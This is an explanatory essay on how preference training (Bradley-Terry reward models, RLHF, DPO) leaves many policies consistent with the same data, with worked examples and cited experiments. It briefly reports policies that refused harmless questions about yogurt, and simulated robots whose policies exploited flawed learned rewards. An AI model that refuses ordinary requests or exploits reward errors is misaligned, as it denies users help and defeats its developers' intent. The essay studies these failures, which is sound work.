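# Many policies fit the same preference data: how training chooses among them

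## Background on preference training and underspecification

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. Developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, ask people or another model which is better, and adjust the language model to favour responses like the better ones. A finite set of comparisons can't cover every question users might ask, so much of what the finished model does depends on how training generalises from those comparisons to other cases.

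Suppose a company runs this training twice on the same comparisons and obtains two models. On pairs held back as a check, each model favours the annotators' preferred response 72 per cent of the time, so the usual measure does not distinguish them. Then a user explains that her sister's fiancé has told her in confidence that he is deep in debt, and asks whether she should warn her sister before the wedding. One model advises her to tell her sister, while the other advises her to keep the confidence and press him to speak up himself. Many pairs in the data favoured candour, but in those pairs being candid never meant breaking a promise. A model could fit the labels with the rule "be candid" or with the rule "be candid unless you gave your word", and get the same score.

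The case is invented, but researchers have produced its structure repeatedly in simpler models. They call it underspecification.

### The training pipeline

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. The pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, gives the example of a pretrained model that responds to a question about the capital of France with more questions, about the capitals of Germany and Italy. In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses until it answers in the expected form.

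*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), points out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one for a model to imitate, above all for properties such as tone or harmlessness. Preference training therefore uses pairs, each consisting of a prompt x, a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r. One pair in the survey comes from PRISM, a dataset of conversations with 1,500 people in 75 countries. A participant asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the user should check recent sources. The participant preferred the second answer. That label alone is consistent with a preference for correct names, for full sentences or for caution.

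To turn such choices into numbers, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden score, its reward r(x, y), and that the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y_c ≻ y_r | x) = σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. A response whose reward is one point higher has a 73 per cent chance, and one whose reward is two points higher has an 88 per cent chance. A reward model is typically a language model with its output layer replaced by one that returns a single number. Training adjusts the model to minimise −log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) ), averaged over the pairs, which pushes the chosen response's reward above the rejected one's. The formula depends only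 on the difference between rewards, so adding a constant to every reward doesn't change its value. This is the simplest of several ways in which the pairs don't fully determine the reward.

Reinforcement learning then puts the reward model to work. From here on it helps to think of the language model as a policy, written π: a rule that gives each possible response to a prompt a probability. The policy produces responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely. The objective is

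maximise over π: E_x [ E_{y∼π(·|x)} r(x, y) − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) ) ]

The objective is to maximize the average reward across the training prompts, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy π_ref, which is usually the model after SFT. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and β sets the size of the penalty per unit of divergence. Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the policy may drift far from its starting point and exploit the reward model's mistakes. When two policies earn the same reward, the penalty also favors the one closer to the reference policy, regardless of what the annotators might have thought of the difference.

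Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the same objective but doesn't use a separate reward model. The policy that maximises the objective has a known mathematical form, so developers can fit it directly to the preference pairs.

OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern for the whole sequence in 2022. By Lambert's account, it used roughly 10,000 examples for SFT, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Developers now run many rounds, add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers such as mathematics, and sometimes train several specialised models (nine for Kimi K3) before merging their skills into one. Because preference training is one component among several and the makers of the leading models do not publish full recipes, outsiders can seldom trace a released model's behaviour to a single stage.

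### Underspecification and its origin

The term "underspecification" in its present sense goes back to D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many predictors that perform equally well on held-out data, which are examples from the same source as the training data that the model never trained on. Let F be all the functions a given architecture can represent, and let F* be the subset whose expected loss on the training distribution is close to the lowest attainable. A pipeline that checks only held-out loss cannot distinguish the members of F*, so something else determines which one it returns. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, call this inductive bias, which they define as the properties of a learning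 algorithm that determine which model it returns for a given dataset.

The 2020 study includes a small example that doesn't involve a neural network. In a standard epidemic model, β now stands for the rate at which infected people pass on a disease and D for the number of days they stay infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, and early case counts reveal only that rate. A disease with β = 0.3 and D = 10 grows at 0.2 per day, as does one with β = 0.7 and D = 2. The two fit the first weeks equally well, but the model predicts that about 30 per cent of the population will be infected at the peak of the first epidemic and under 5 per cent at the peak of the second. D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by gradient descent and found that the forecast depended on the initial value of D.

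For deep networks they could not write down F*, so they sampled from it. They kept the data, architecture and training procedure fixed, changed some small detail, usually only the random seed, and trained again. The seed is the number that determines the random parts of a run, such as the initial weights and the order of examples. They confirmed that the resulting models had nearly the same held-out performance, then stress-tested them.

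A stress test gives a model inputs designed to reveal one particular property, whereas an ordinary test uses more examples from the same source as the training data. Some stress tests divide a test set into groups, such as by patients' skin type, and compare accuracy between them. Others change all the inputs in a known way, such as by adding simulated snow to photographs. Contrastive tests change one detail of a single input and check whether the output changes when it should not.

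Fifty image classifiers that differed only in seed averaged 75.9 per cent on the standard ImageNet test, with a standard deviation of about a tenth of a percentage point. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, their average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A model's score on the standard test was a poor predictor of its score on the pixelated images. Ten models fine-tuned to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina also varied more in accuracy on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test. Two of these models were calibrated almost identically on the four camera types in the training data but quite differently on the fifth.

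The language experiment is the closest to a question of values. The researchers pretrained the language model BERT five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each copy twenty times to rate how similar two sentences are. All the models agreed with human ratings about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. A contrastive test then compared each model's ratings for pairs such as "a woman is walking" and "a doctor is walking" with its ratings when "a man" replaced "a woman". The gaps between these ratings correlated with the real share of women in each profession only loosely in some models (0.3) and closely in others (0.7). Accuracy on the task poorly predicted which models relied on the stereotype, so the task did not require it. The pretraining and fine-tuning seeds both affected this reliance.

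Some cases are weaker. Among ten classifiers of skin conditions, sampling noise could explain the differences in accuracy within most skin types. Only one group showed a more systematic spread, and the researchers call that analysis exploratory. The study is also old. Its BERT models had 340 million parameters and returned scores and labels, not advice. It shows that the phenomenon exists and gives a way to look for it, but measuring the size of the effect in current language models would require repeated runs of those models.

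### Failures that resemble underspecification

A preference-trained model can give a bad answer for other reasons, and the remedies differ.

The training signal may be wrong. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) reports an example from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness. When the experimenters weighted harmlessness heavily, policies refused to answer "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The reward model used in training rewarded these refusals, while a held-out reward model penalised them. The fault affected all the training methods in the comparison alike. A developer who reran the training with new seeds would get more policies that refuse to discuss yogurt, because the reward favours refusal. The comparison does not show whether the reward model's labels were bad, or were sound but did not establish how to treat harmless questions.

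The standard test on held-out examples detects ordinary overfitting, because a model that has learned accidental features of its training examples does worse on held-out ones. Underspecification is harder to recognise because underspecified models pass this test by definition.

Underspecification can be confused with a mismatch between training and deployment, which D'Amour and colleagues call structural failure. They give the example of a skin lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The marks carried information that the rest of the image might lack, so a classifier that did not use them could not reach the best held-out score. Every well-fitted model would therefore use the ink and fail on patients whose lesions no doctor had yet marked. Under underspecification, at least one top-scoring model has the desired behaviour, but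 the pipeline may not return it. Repeating the training helps to distinguish the two problems, because a structural fault recurs in much the same form from run to run, whereas underspecified models fail in different ways.

In that test, disagreement between repeated runs shows that the data did not fix the answer. If the runs agree, the data may have fixed it, but the runs also share a starting model, a loss and an order of training stages, and any of these could lead every run to the same answer. D'Amour and colleagues therefore describe their method as a conservative indicator. If two policies give the sister the same advice, the cause may be the comparisons or the shared starting model, and distinguishing these explanations requires an experiment that changes the starting model.

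### The Rashomon set and predictive multiplicity

Statisticians knew well before 2020 that many models can perform almost equally well on the same data. Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting and equally plausible accounts of one event. The Rashomon set is the set of models whose performance is too close to give a developer a reason to prefer one to another. Predictive multiplicity is the disagreement among these models about individual cases. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019), Marx, Calmon and Ustun measured it on records used to predict whether offenders will reoffend. Among models within one percentage point of the best error rate, they found one that reversed the prediction for 17 per cent of people. For 44 per cent of people, at least one of these models reversed the prediction. On a related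 dataset about violent offences, 72.9 per cent of African-Americans received conflicting predictions from the set, compared with 37.2 per cent of white people.

*Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers, generalises the definition in a way that suits preference training. Two models exhibit multiplicity if they differ by no more than a small tolerance on every performance measure the developer uses, and by more than some threshold on another measure that matters. If the performance measure is agreement with held-out preference labels and the other measure is a test of expressed values, the definition describes the two models that disagreed about the fiancé's debts.

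Underspecification overlaps with the older terms "Rashomon set" and "predictive multiplicity", but Teney and colleagues observe that work on those concerns models that conflict on data like the training data. Underspecification in their sense concerns behaviour off-distribution, on inputs unlike those in the training and held-out data. In a dataset where birds nearly always appear against foliage and cars against streets, a classifier that recognises shapes and one that recognises backgrounds can give identical answers on all the training and test data. There is then no predictive multiplicity, but the two classifiers disagree about a pigeon on a pavement. Teney and colleagues therefore argue that held-out performance cannot identify the model that will generalise as desired unless the developer adds a further assumption. Disagreements over values can be of either kind, but those that matter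 most here are off-distribution, since no one has labelled the cases in question.

Ganesh and colleagues also sort the choices that determine which member of the set a developer ends up with. Developers make some choices intentionally, knowing their effect; some by convention, because a setting is popular or came with the software; and some arbitrarily, such as the seed. Most choices are a mix of these. For instance, a developer may set the strength β of the KL penalty by deciding how far the model should be allowed to move from the reference model, or may keep the default without reconsidering it.

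### When the fitted object is a policy

Everything so far also applies to reward models, which are ordinary predictors that take a prompt and a response and return a score. A policy differs from a reward model in ways that make the policy's underspecification larger and harder to detect.

Unlike a classifier, a policy writes much of its own input, since each token it produces becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next. A small difference in how two policies open a reply can therefore lead to quite different replies. Held-out pairs don't measure this effect, because they only test which of two finished texts the model favours, and the model may never produce anything like either.

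A reward model learns from responses that annotators saw, but reinforcement learning applies it to responses that the policy generates, and these change as the policy changes. Liu and colleagues explain that a reward model can be accurate on average over the labelled comparisons, and optimisation will still concentrate on the responses it overrates, including kinds that were rare or absent in the data. Two reward models that are equally accurate on held-out pairs may overrate different responses. Policies trained against them can then diverge, and the harder the optimisation, the less the reward models' equal accuracy on those pairs limits the divergence.

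Experiments support the weaker part of this claim, that accuracy on labelled pairs guarantees little about the policy. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) built ten reward models from copies of one dataset, after randomly flipping a different share of the labels in each copy. They treated each model in turn as the true standard and the others as imperfect substitutes, and trained policies with no KL penalty. A substitute's accuracy predicted how well its policy did by the true standard, with a rank correlation of 0.75 when the reward model picked the best of several responses from the policy, and 0.61 under reinforcement learning. Yet reward models of similar accuracy could lead to policies of quite different quality. Because the flipped labels differed between models, this is evidence about the limits of accuracy rather than a clean case of underspecification,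 which would require identical data. Razin and colleagues report a compatible result in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025). They trained a language model of 2.8 billion parameters against several reward models and found that a perfectly accurate one did worse than less accurate ones when it scored the policy's responses almost equally, because such small differences provided little training signal.

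The remaining difference is that questions of value often have no agreed answer by which to rank models. Every pixelated photograph in the ImageNet experiment had a correct label, and every retina either showed disease or did not, so the stress tests could show which models were better, as well as that they differed. Annotators differ in their values as well as in their attention and expertise. Liu and colleagues regard the choice of target as the central statistical difficulty, because a developer could aim at average preferences, those of a subgroup, those of each individual, or some compromise that no group strongly rejects. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark built to test reward models on diverse preferences, notes that existing benchmarks mostly assume a single universal preference.

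Disagreement among annotators probably also increases the number of policies that fit the data. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) describes the Rashomon effect as prevalent in noisy prediction tasks, and preference labels are noisy. When no model can come close to matching all the held-out labels, models can get different pairs wrong and still have the same accuracy.

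Human judgement of the finished policy is not a fully independent check on training. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a survey by Casper and colleagues, points out that developers generally use reward models where they do not know the true reward, so they evaluate them indirectly, by training a policy and judging what it writes. Because this judgement relies on human approval, which was also the training signal, failures in training and evaluation tend to coincide. A stress test on values avoids part of this problem because it checks only whether two policies differ on a stated question. It would show that the company's two models give conflicting advice about the fiancé's debts, but not which advice is right, and the company would have to choose between them using something other than its preference data.

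## What a set of preference pairs leaves undetermined

Preference pairs can fail to determine a reward function for two reasons. The developer may have too few pairs, in which case collecting more would narrow the range of rewards that fit. Or the pairs may be of a kind that cannot distinguish certain reward functions, however many are collected. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would fix its value. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) apply this idea to preference learning. They imagine a dataset that contains every possible comparison, repeated endlessly, and ask whether it is enough to recover a reward function that leads to the same behaviour as the one that generated the labels.

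A set of preference pairs can leave four things undetermined: a constant added to every reward for one prompt, the scale of the rewards when the labels contain no noise, the rewards of responses that nobody compared, and the separate weights of features that always vary together. More data removes only some of these ambiguities, and only some of them affect the trained policy.

### A test for harmful ambiguity

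*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) offers a way to tell harmful ambiguity from harmless. Possible reward functions are grouped together if they would produce exactly the same data. A developer can use the labels to find the right group, but not to pick out the true reward function within it. This ambiguity is harmless if all the reward functions in each group lead to the same policy. Otherwise, a reward function can fit every label and still give the wrong policy.

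In symbols, let f(R) be the data that a reward function R would produce, and g(R) the policy that a developer would obtain from it. The data suffice if, for every two reward functions R₁ and R₂,

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

Whether an ambiguity matters depends on the purpose as well as the dataset. A developer who only wants to know which of two replies annotators prefer needs less information from the labels than one who must weigh a large gain on one point against a small loss on another. Skalse and colleagues also prove that anything computed from an ambiguous object inherits its ambiguity, so DPO cannot recover a distinction that the labels do not contain.

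The theorems assume unlimited data and annotators who follow the choice rule exactly. Real datasets are finite and annotators are less consistent, so a developer should expect more ambiguity than the theorems describe.

### Constants and scale

The constant that cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula can differ from prompt to prompt, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) state in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that adding any function of the prompt alone to the reward leaves the likelihood of the labels unchanged. If r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x), then c(x) cancels in every comparison. However many pairs are collected, they can't determine whether a good poem written for one prompt should get a higher reward than a good proof written for another.

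This freedom is harmless. A policy always gives some response to prompt x, and every response gains the same c(x), so

Σ_y π(y|x) [ r(x, y) + c(x) ] = Σ_y π(y|x) r(x, y) + c(x)

Adding the same constant to the reward for every response to a prompt raises every policy's average reward on that prompt by the same amount. The KL penalty does not depend on the reward, so the best policy stays the same. Skalse and colleagues prove a more general result for tasks with many steps, where the permitted change is "potential shaping", which adds to each step's reward the (discounted) change in some function of the state. When the task is a single response to a prompt, potential shaping reduces to adding a constant for each prompt.

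Adding a constant to the reward can cause problems in other settings. In robot control, a reward model often scores each time step, and annotators compare clips of equal length, so a constant added to every step cancels. But if the robot's runs can differ in length, a positive constant rewards it for taking longer to finish. Knox and colleagues prove that the usual model of preferences, which adds up the rewards within a clip, may fail to identify an equivalent reward function when runs differ in length. A language model's reward model usually avoids this problem by giving one score to the whole response.

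Preference labels determine the scale of the rewards only if the labels are noisy. If annotators prefer one response 80 per cent of the time, the Bradley-Terry model puts its reward 1.386 above the other's, and at 95 per cent the gap is 2.944. If they prefer it every time, no finite gap fits best, because the loss −log σ(d) keeps falling as the gap d grows. The labels then determine only the order of the rewards. Skalse and colleagues conclude that noisy comparisons, with noise of the assumed form, contain more information than perfect ones.

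*Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026) restates the exact condition, proved by Ford in 1957, for a unique, finite set of rewards to fit the comparisons best. If each comparison is an arrow from winner to loser, the arrows must form a path from any response to any other, which requires some upsets. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that often at most one user scores a given pair. A prompt with one labelled pair has one arrow and no path back, so its label looks certain however much annotators would have disagreed. In practice the rewards stay finite because the reward model shares its parameters across prompts and labels on other prompts push the opposite way, or because the developer stops training early or penalises large weights.

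An error in the overall scale of the rewards is fairly easy to compensate for. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving β, the strength of the KL penalty, and developers can tune β by looking at the results. Errors in the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards are worse, and even perfect labels can't rule them out. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 put three responses in the same order as rewards of 0, 1 and 10, but no change to β turns the policy for one set into the policy for the other.

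### Responses that nobody compared

Suppose annotators compared response A with B and response C with D, all for the same prompt. The labels constrain the reward gap within each pair but not the gap between A and C. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review, defines identifiability using a graph in which each comparison links two items. If the graph is connected, the rewards are identifiable once the developer fixes the overall constant.

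The per-prompt constant is undetermined for the same reason, since annotators never compare answers to different prompts. This is harmless because a policy never has to choose between such answers, whereas it does have to choose between A and C.

Adding more pairs closes this gap for the responses they include. According to Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, closing it everywhere requires every prompt and pair of responses to have some chance of entering the data. This is infeasible for text in practice, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token replies, so nearly every reply that a policy could write will remain uncompared. The same gap affects the probabilities that DPO assigns to such replies. A reward model has to score uncompared replies by what they share with replies that annotators saw. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar show that this can work if a limited set of features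 determines the reward and the data contain every combination of those features.

### Features that always vary together

Liu and colleagues point out that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, fitting the Bradley-Terry model amounts to logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. The labels constrain only the combinations of weights that change the reward difference for at least one pair in the data.

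Take the smallest case, with two features:

r = w₁ · (honest) + w₂ · (agreeable)

In every pair, one response leads the other by 1 on honesty and by 1 on agreeableness, and annotators prefer it 80 per cent of the time. The difference in reward is w₁ + w₂, so the best fit satisfies σ(w₁ + w₂) = 0.8, or

w₁ + w₂ = ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.386

Every pair of weights on this line gives the same predictions and loss on the training pairs, and the same accuracy on held-out pairs of the same kind. If the features conflict, so that one response is more honest by 1 and less agreeable by 1, the log-odds of preferring the more honest response are w₁ − w₂. The data do not limit that difference in either direction.

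| w₁ (honest) | w₂ (agreeable) | Predicted preference for the leading response, training pairs | Predicted preference for the honest response, conflict pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.386 | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.693 | 0.693 | 80% | 50% |
| 0 | 1.386 | 80% | 20% |
| 3 | −1.614 | 80% | 99% |

Optimisation magnifies the disagreement. The policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective multiplies the reference policy's odds between two responses by e^(Δr/β), where Δr is the difference in their rewards. With β = 0.1, the weights in the top row multiply the odds of the honest response by about a million, and those in the third row divide them by a million. Which point on the line gradient descent returns depends on the model it starts from.

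All the points on the line belong to one data group by the test of Skalse and colleagues, but they fall into different use groups as soon as a user's question sets honesty against agreeableness. The difference w₁ − w₂ cancels only in the annotators' choices, whereas a per-prompt constant also cancels in the policy's. The promise to the sister's fiancé is a simpler case. No training pair involved a broken promise, so the labels don't constrain the weight of promise-keeping.

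HH-RLHF, the dataset with the question about yogurt, has a perfect confound of this kind between the objective and the type of prompt. Annotators judged responses to one set of prompts for helpfulness and responses to another set, designed to elicit harmful behaviour, for harmlessness. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained three kinds of reward model on data arranged this way, with the objective given as an input. They then tested the models on the missing combinations, such as ordinary requests judged for harmlessness, using synthetic labels from earlier work. All three scored just under 55 per cent, where guessing would give 50.

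### Early experiments on causal confusion

Causal confusion is a learner's reliance on a feature that accompanies what people care about but isn't part of it. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) was the first systematic study of it in learning from preferences. The study used simulated robots because a simulator supplies a true reward to check the learned one against. In Reacher, an arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings food on a spoon to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm.

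The researchers added varying amounts of random action to a well-trained policy to get runs of varying quality, then labelled pairs of runs by the true reward. They fitted a reward model to the labels, trained a new policy on that model's scores, and compared this policy with one trained on the true reward.

| Task | Held-out accuracy, 52,326 pairs | Success, 780 pairs | Success, 7,140 pairs | Success, 52,326 pairs | Success, true reward |
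|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 4% | 5% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 6% | 44% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 0% | 0.3% | 1% | 97% |

In Reacher, the true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the effort spent. The reward model also received distractor features, including the angles and speeds of the joints. Fast movement was slightly correlated with high reward in the training runs, and the policy trained on the learned reward learned to fold the arm and spin it. This policy earned 45.0 under the learned reward, while the policy trained on the true reward earned 3.4. Under the true reward, they earned −42.7 and −5.6 respectively. Reinforcement learning had therefore optimized the learned reward successfully, but that reward was wrong. Removing the distractors greatly improved the policy.

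Removing irrelevant features did not help in Feeding, where the misleading feature was relevant to the task. Nearly all the runs in the training data approached the mouth from the front, so the signed distance from spoon to mouth ranked them much as the absolute distance would have. A policy trained to reduce the signed distance carried the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. Adding a penalty for straying from the states in the training data, similar to the KL penalty used with language models, made the results worse because the policy exploited errors in the penalty too.

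These were small networks without pretraining, and the results are averages over three runs. The learned rewards also did not quite tie with the true reward, which had generated the labels and would have scored 100 per cent on held-out pairs. In Itch Scratching, part of the trouble was that the network could not identify scratches. Performance rose sharply when the researchers supplied that information as an input.

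*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) trains reward models on preferences in which size and colour are perfectly correlated. A robot arm has to pick, push, place or pull the larger of two cubes, and within each task the larger cube always has the same colour. Standard reward models working from camera images ranked between 83 and 100 per cent of held-out pairs correctly. When the colours were swapped, their accuracy fell to 17 per cent for picking, 61 for pushing, 46 for placing and 5 for pulling. Models that received the simulator's state instead of images scored 54, 99, 83 and 87 per cent on the same test. The correlation was the same for both sets of models, so the labels cannot explain why the image models mostly followed colour and the state models mostly followed size.

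### Whether more comparisons would help

In the two-feature example, comparing more pairs of the same kind would make the estimate of w₁ + w₂ more precise but give no information about w₁ − w₂. The standard error for w₁ + w₂ would be 0.25 with 100 pairs and 0.025 with 10,000. More pairs also leave the per-prompt constant undetermined, though nobody needs to know it. They do recover the scale of the rewards if annotators see the same or linked pairs repeatedly and sometimes disagree.

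Features in real text are seldom perfectly correlated, and here the objection has more force. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar took UltraFeedback, a dataset with separate ratings for truthfulness and for following instructions, and built training sets in which the correlation between the two ratings ranged from 0 to 0.9. (In the full dataset it is 0.63.) They labelled the pairs using a fixed weighting of both ratings. As the correlation rose, accuracy on held-out pairs with the same correlation as the training data fell only slightly, from 69.3 to 67.6 per cent. On pairs where one response was rated higher for truthfulness and the other for following instructions, it fell from 64.5 to 57.8 per cent. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call this a statistical problem rather than a failure of identifiability, since unlimited data would solve it. But only the few pairs in which the two features conflict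 provide much of the information needed, so a developer has to pay for many labels to get a little of it.

The robot experiments are consistent with this. When Tien and colleagues used 67 times as many pairs, success in Feeding rose from 6 to 60 per cent but barely improved in the other two tasks. In a further task, making a simulated animal run, larger datasets did produce a reward function roughly in line with the true one, which depends almost entirely on forward speed. When size and colour were exactly tied, Hwang and colleagues saw only marginal gains in the standard reward models from increasing the comparisons per task from 200 to 2,000.

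Adding different kinds of pairs can resolve ambiguities that more pairs of the same kind would leave. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that 50 extra comparisons, chosen to rule out the constant-per-step ambiguity in a control task, produced near-optimal behaviour more often. Finding such pairs automatically is harder. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) tested two standard methods for selecting the most informative comparisons. On six grid-world tasks with misleading features, these methods often showed no statistically significant difference from the ordinary procedure. The paper's own method, which builds a full ranking of the runs, did better on most tasks, though the statistical evidence was modest. Tien and colleagues repeatedly added comparisons that included the newest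 policy's behaviour, but the learned reward still led to poor policies.

Annotators can also provide more than a choice between two responses. When Hwang and colleagues attached a reason to each label ("the cube is larger") and trained the reward model to base its preference on that reason, accuracy on the colour-swapped picking task rose from 54 to 82 per cent, and to 91 per cent with 2,000 comparisons. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that pairwise choices are not enough to determine whether people who like one response also tend to like another, but that choices of the best of three are.

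Ordinary comparisons, however many, also cannot separate the quality of a response from the attention and default tendencies of the annotators who judge it. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models the log-odds of a choice as the difference in reward multiplied by the annotator's attention to that pair, plus a default tendency such as a liking for confident prose. An even split of votes may then mean that two responses are equally good, or that one contains a serious flaw that few annotators notice. Xing proves that for any set of rewards, some pattern of default tendencies reproduces the observed choices exactly.

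Uneven attention can even reverse a ranking. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C, and annotators prefer A to B 60 per cent of the time, A to C 60 per cent, and B to C 88 per cent. The majority is right about every pair, yet the best-fitting Bradley-Terry rewards put B above A. Votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare the answers of two models, contain inconsistencies that no single score per model can represent. Uneven attention would produce such inconsistencies, but so would differences in users' tastes.

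When many reward functions fit the feedback, a developer can keep all of them rather than choose one. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) takes this approach and proposes a robust way of acting on the whole set. Ordinary preference training instead returns a single policy. Skalse and colleagues observe that in situations very different from those in training, a learned reward's values depend mostly on the inductive bias of the learning algorithm.

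## How offline objectives such as DPO choose among policies

An offline objective trains a policy on a fixed set of preference pairs, without sampling new responses from the policy. DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the best known. On real data, it can produce a different policy from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older method that uses a reward model, although early papers described the two as equivalent. A reward model scores every response, including those nobody compared, whereas the DPO loss depends only on the responses in the pairs.

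### From the penalised objective to the DPO loss

For a single prompt, which the notation can then omit, the KL-penalised objective is

J(π) = Σ_y π(y) [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

Consider the policy that multiplies each response's reference probability by an exponential function of its reward:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z, where Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β )

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

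r(y) = β log( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β log Z

and substituting this for r(y) in the objective gives

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL( π ‖ π* )

The first term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π* is the only optimal policy. A response that π_ref never produces also has probability zero under π*, however high its reward.

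DPO uses the rearranged formula in the opposite direction. Any policy π has an implicit reward, β log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ), which is the reward that would make π optimal. The term β log Z is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels, as any per-prompt constant does. Putting the difference in implicit rewards into the Bradley-Terry loss gives the DPO loss for one pair:

L_DPO = −log σ( β log( π(y_c)/π_ref(y_c) ) − β log( π(y_r)/π_ref(y_r) ) )

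Minimising its average over the pairs is ordinary supervised learning.

Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) show in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* when this shortcut leads to the same policy as the longer route. If annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model for some reward r, the π* for that reward minimises the expected DPO loss, whichever responses the pairs contain. It is the only minimiser if every possible response has some chance of appearing in the pairs. The result also assumes unlimited data and a policy that can represent any distribution. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) add in *The Importance of Online Data* that the usual claim of equivalence requires the implicit reward to match the true reward on every prompt and response, whereas supervised learning can at best make it accurate on average over responses like those in the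 data.

### Three responses and one comparison

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, y₁, y₂ and y₃. The reference policy gives each a probability of one third, and β = 1. Annotators compare only y₁ with y₂ and prefer y₁ 80 per cent of the time. The DPO loss is lowest when the implicit rewards of y₁ and y₂ differ by ln 4, and because π_ref is uniform this means

π(y₁) / π(y₂) = 4

The loss places no condition on y₃, so very different policies minimise it:

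| Policy (y₁, y₂, y₃) | DPO loss | Reward for y₃ that would make it optimal | KL from π_ref |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2, 0) | 0.500 | −∞ | 0.60 |
| (0.4, 0.1, 0.5) | 0.500 | 1.61 | 0.16 |
| (0.04, 0.01, 0.95) | 0.500 | 4.55 | 0.88 |

The third column shows what happens with an explicit reward model. Fitted to the same labels, the model might give y₁ a reward of 1.386 and y₂ a reward of 0. It must also score y₃, and the policy depends on that score. A score of 0 leads to the policy (0.67, 0.17, 0.17), and a score of 4.55 leads to the one in the bottom row. Using a reward model therefore moves the ambiguity from the policy to the reward model, and the resulting policy depends on how that model extrapolates.

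DPO training still returns one policy, but which one depends on how the policy is parameterized, even when the labels, loss and starting probabilities are the same. If the policy has a separate adjustable score for each response, gradient descent raises the score of y₁, lowers that of y₂ by the same amount and leaves that of y₃ unchanged. The resulting probabilities of y₁, y₂ and y₃ are 0.57, 0.14 and 0.29. If the policy instead has a single adjustable weight, on a feature such as warmth whose value is 1 for y₁, 0 for y₂ and 2 for y₃, making y₁ four times as likely as y₂ also makes y₃ sixteen times as likely as y₂. The probabilities are then 0.19, 0.05 and 0.76.

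### Coverage

Calandriello and colleagues show that DPO has infinitely many solutions whenever some responses cannot appear in the pairs. Any solution can be turned into another by multiplying the probabilities of all the sampled responses by the same factor, however small, and distributing the remaining probability over the unsampled responses in any way. The ratios between sampled responses stay the same, so the loss does too. The three policies in the table correspond to factors of 1, 0.5 and 0.05.

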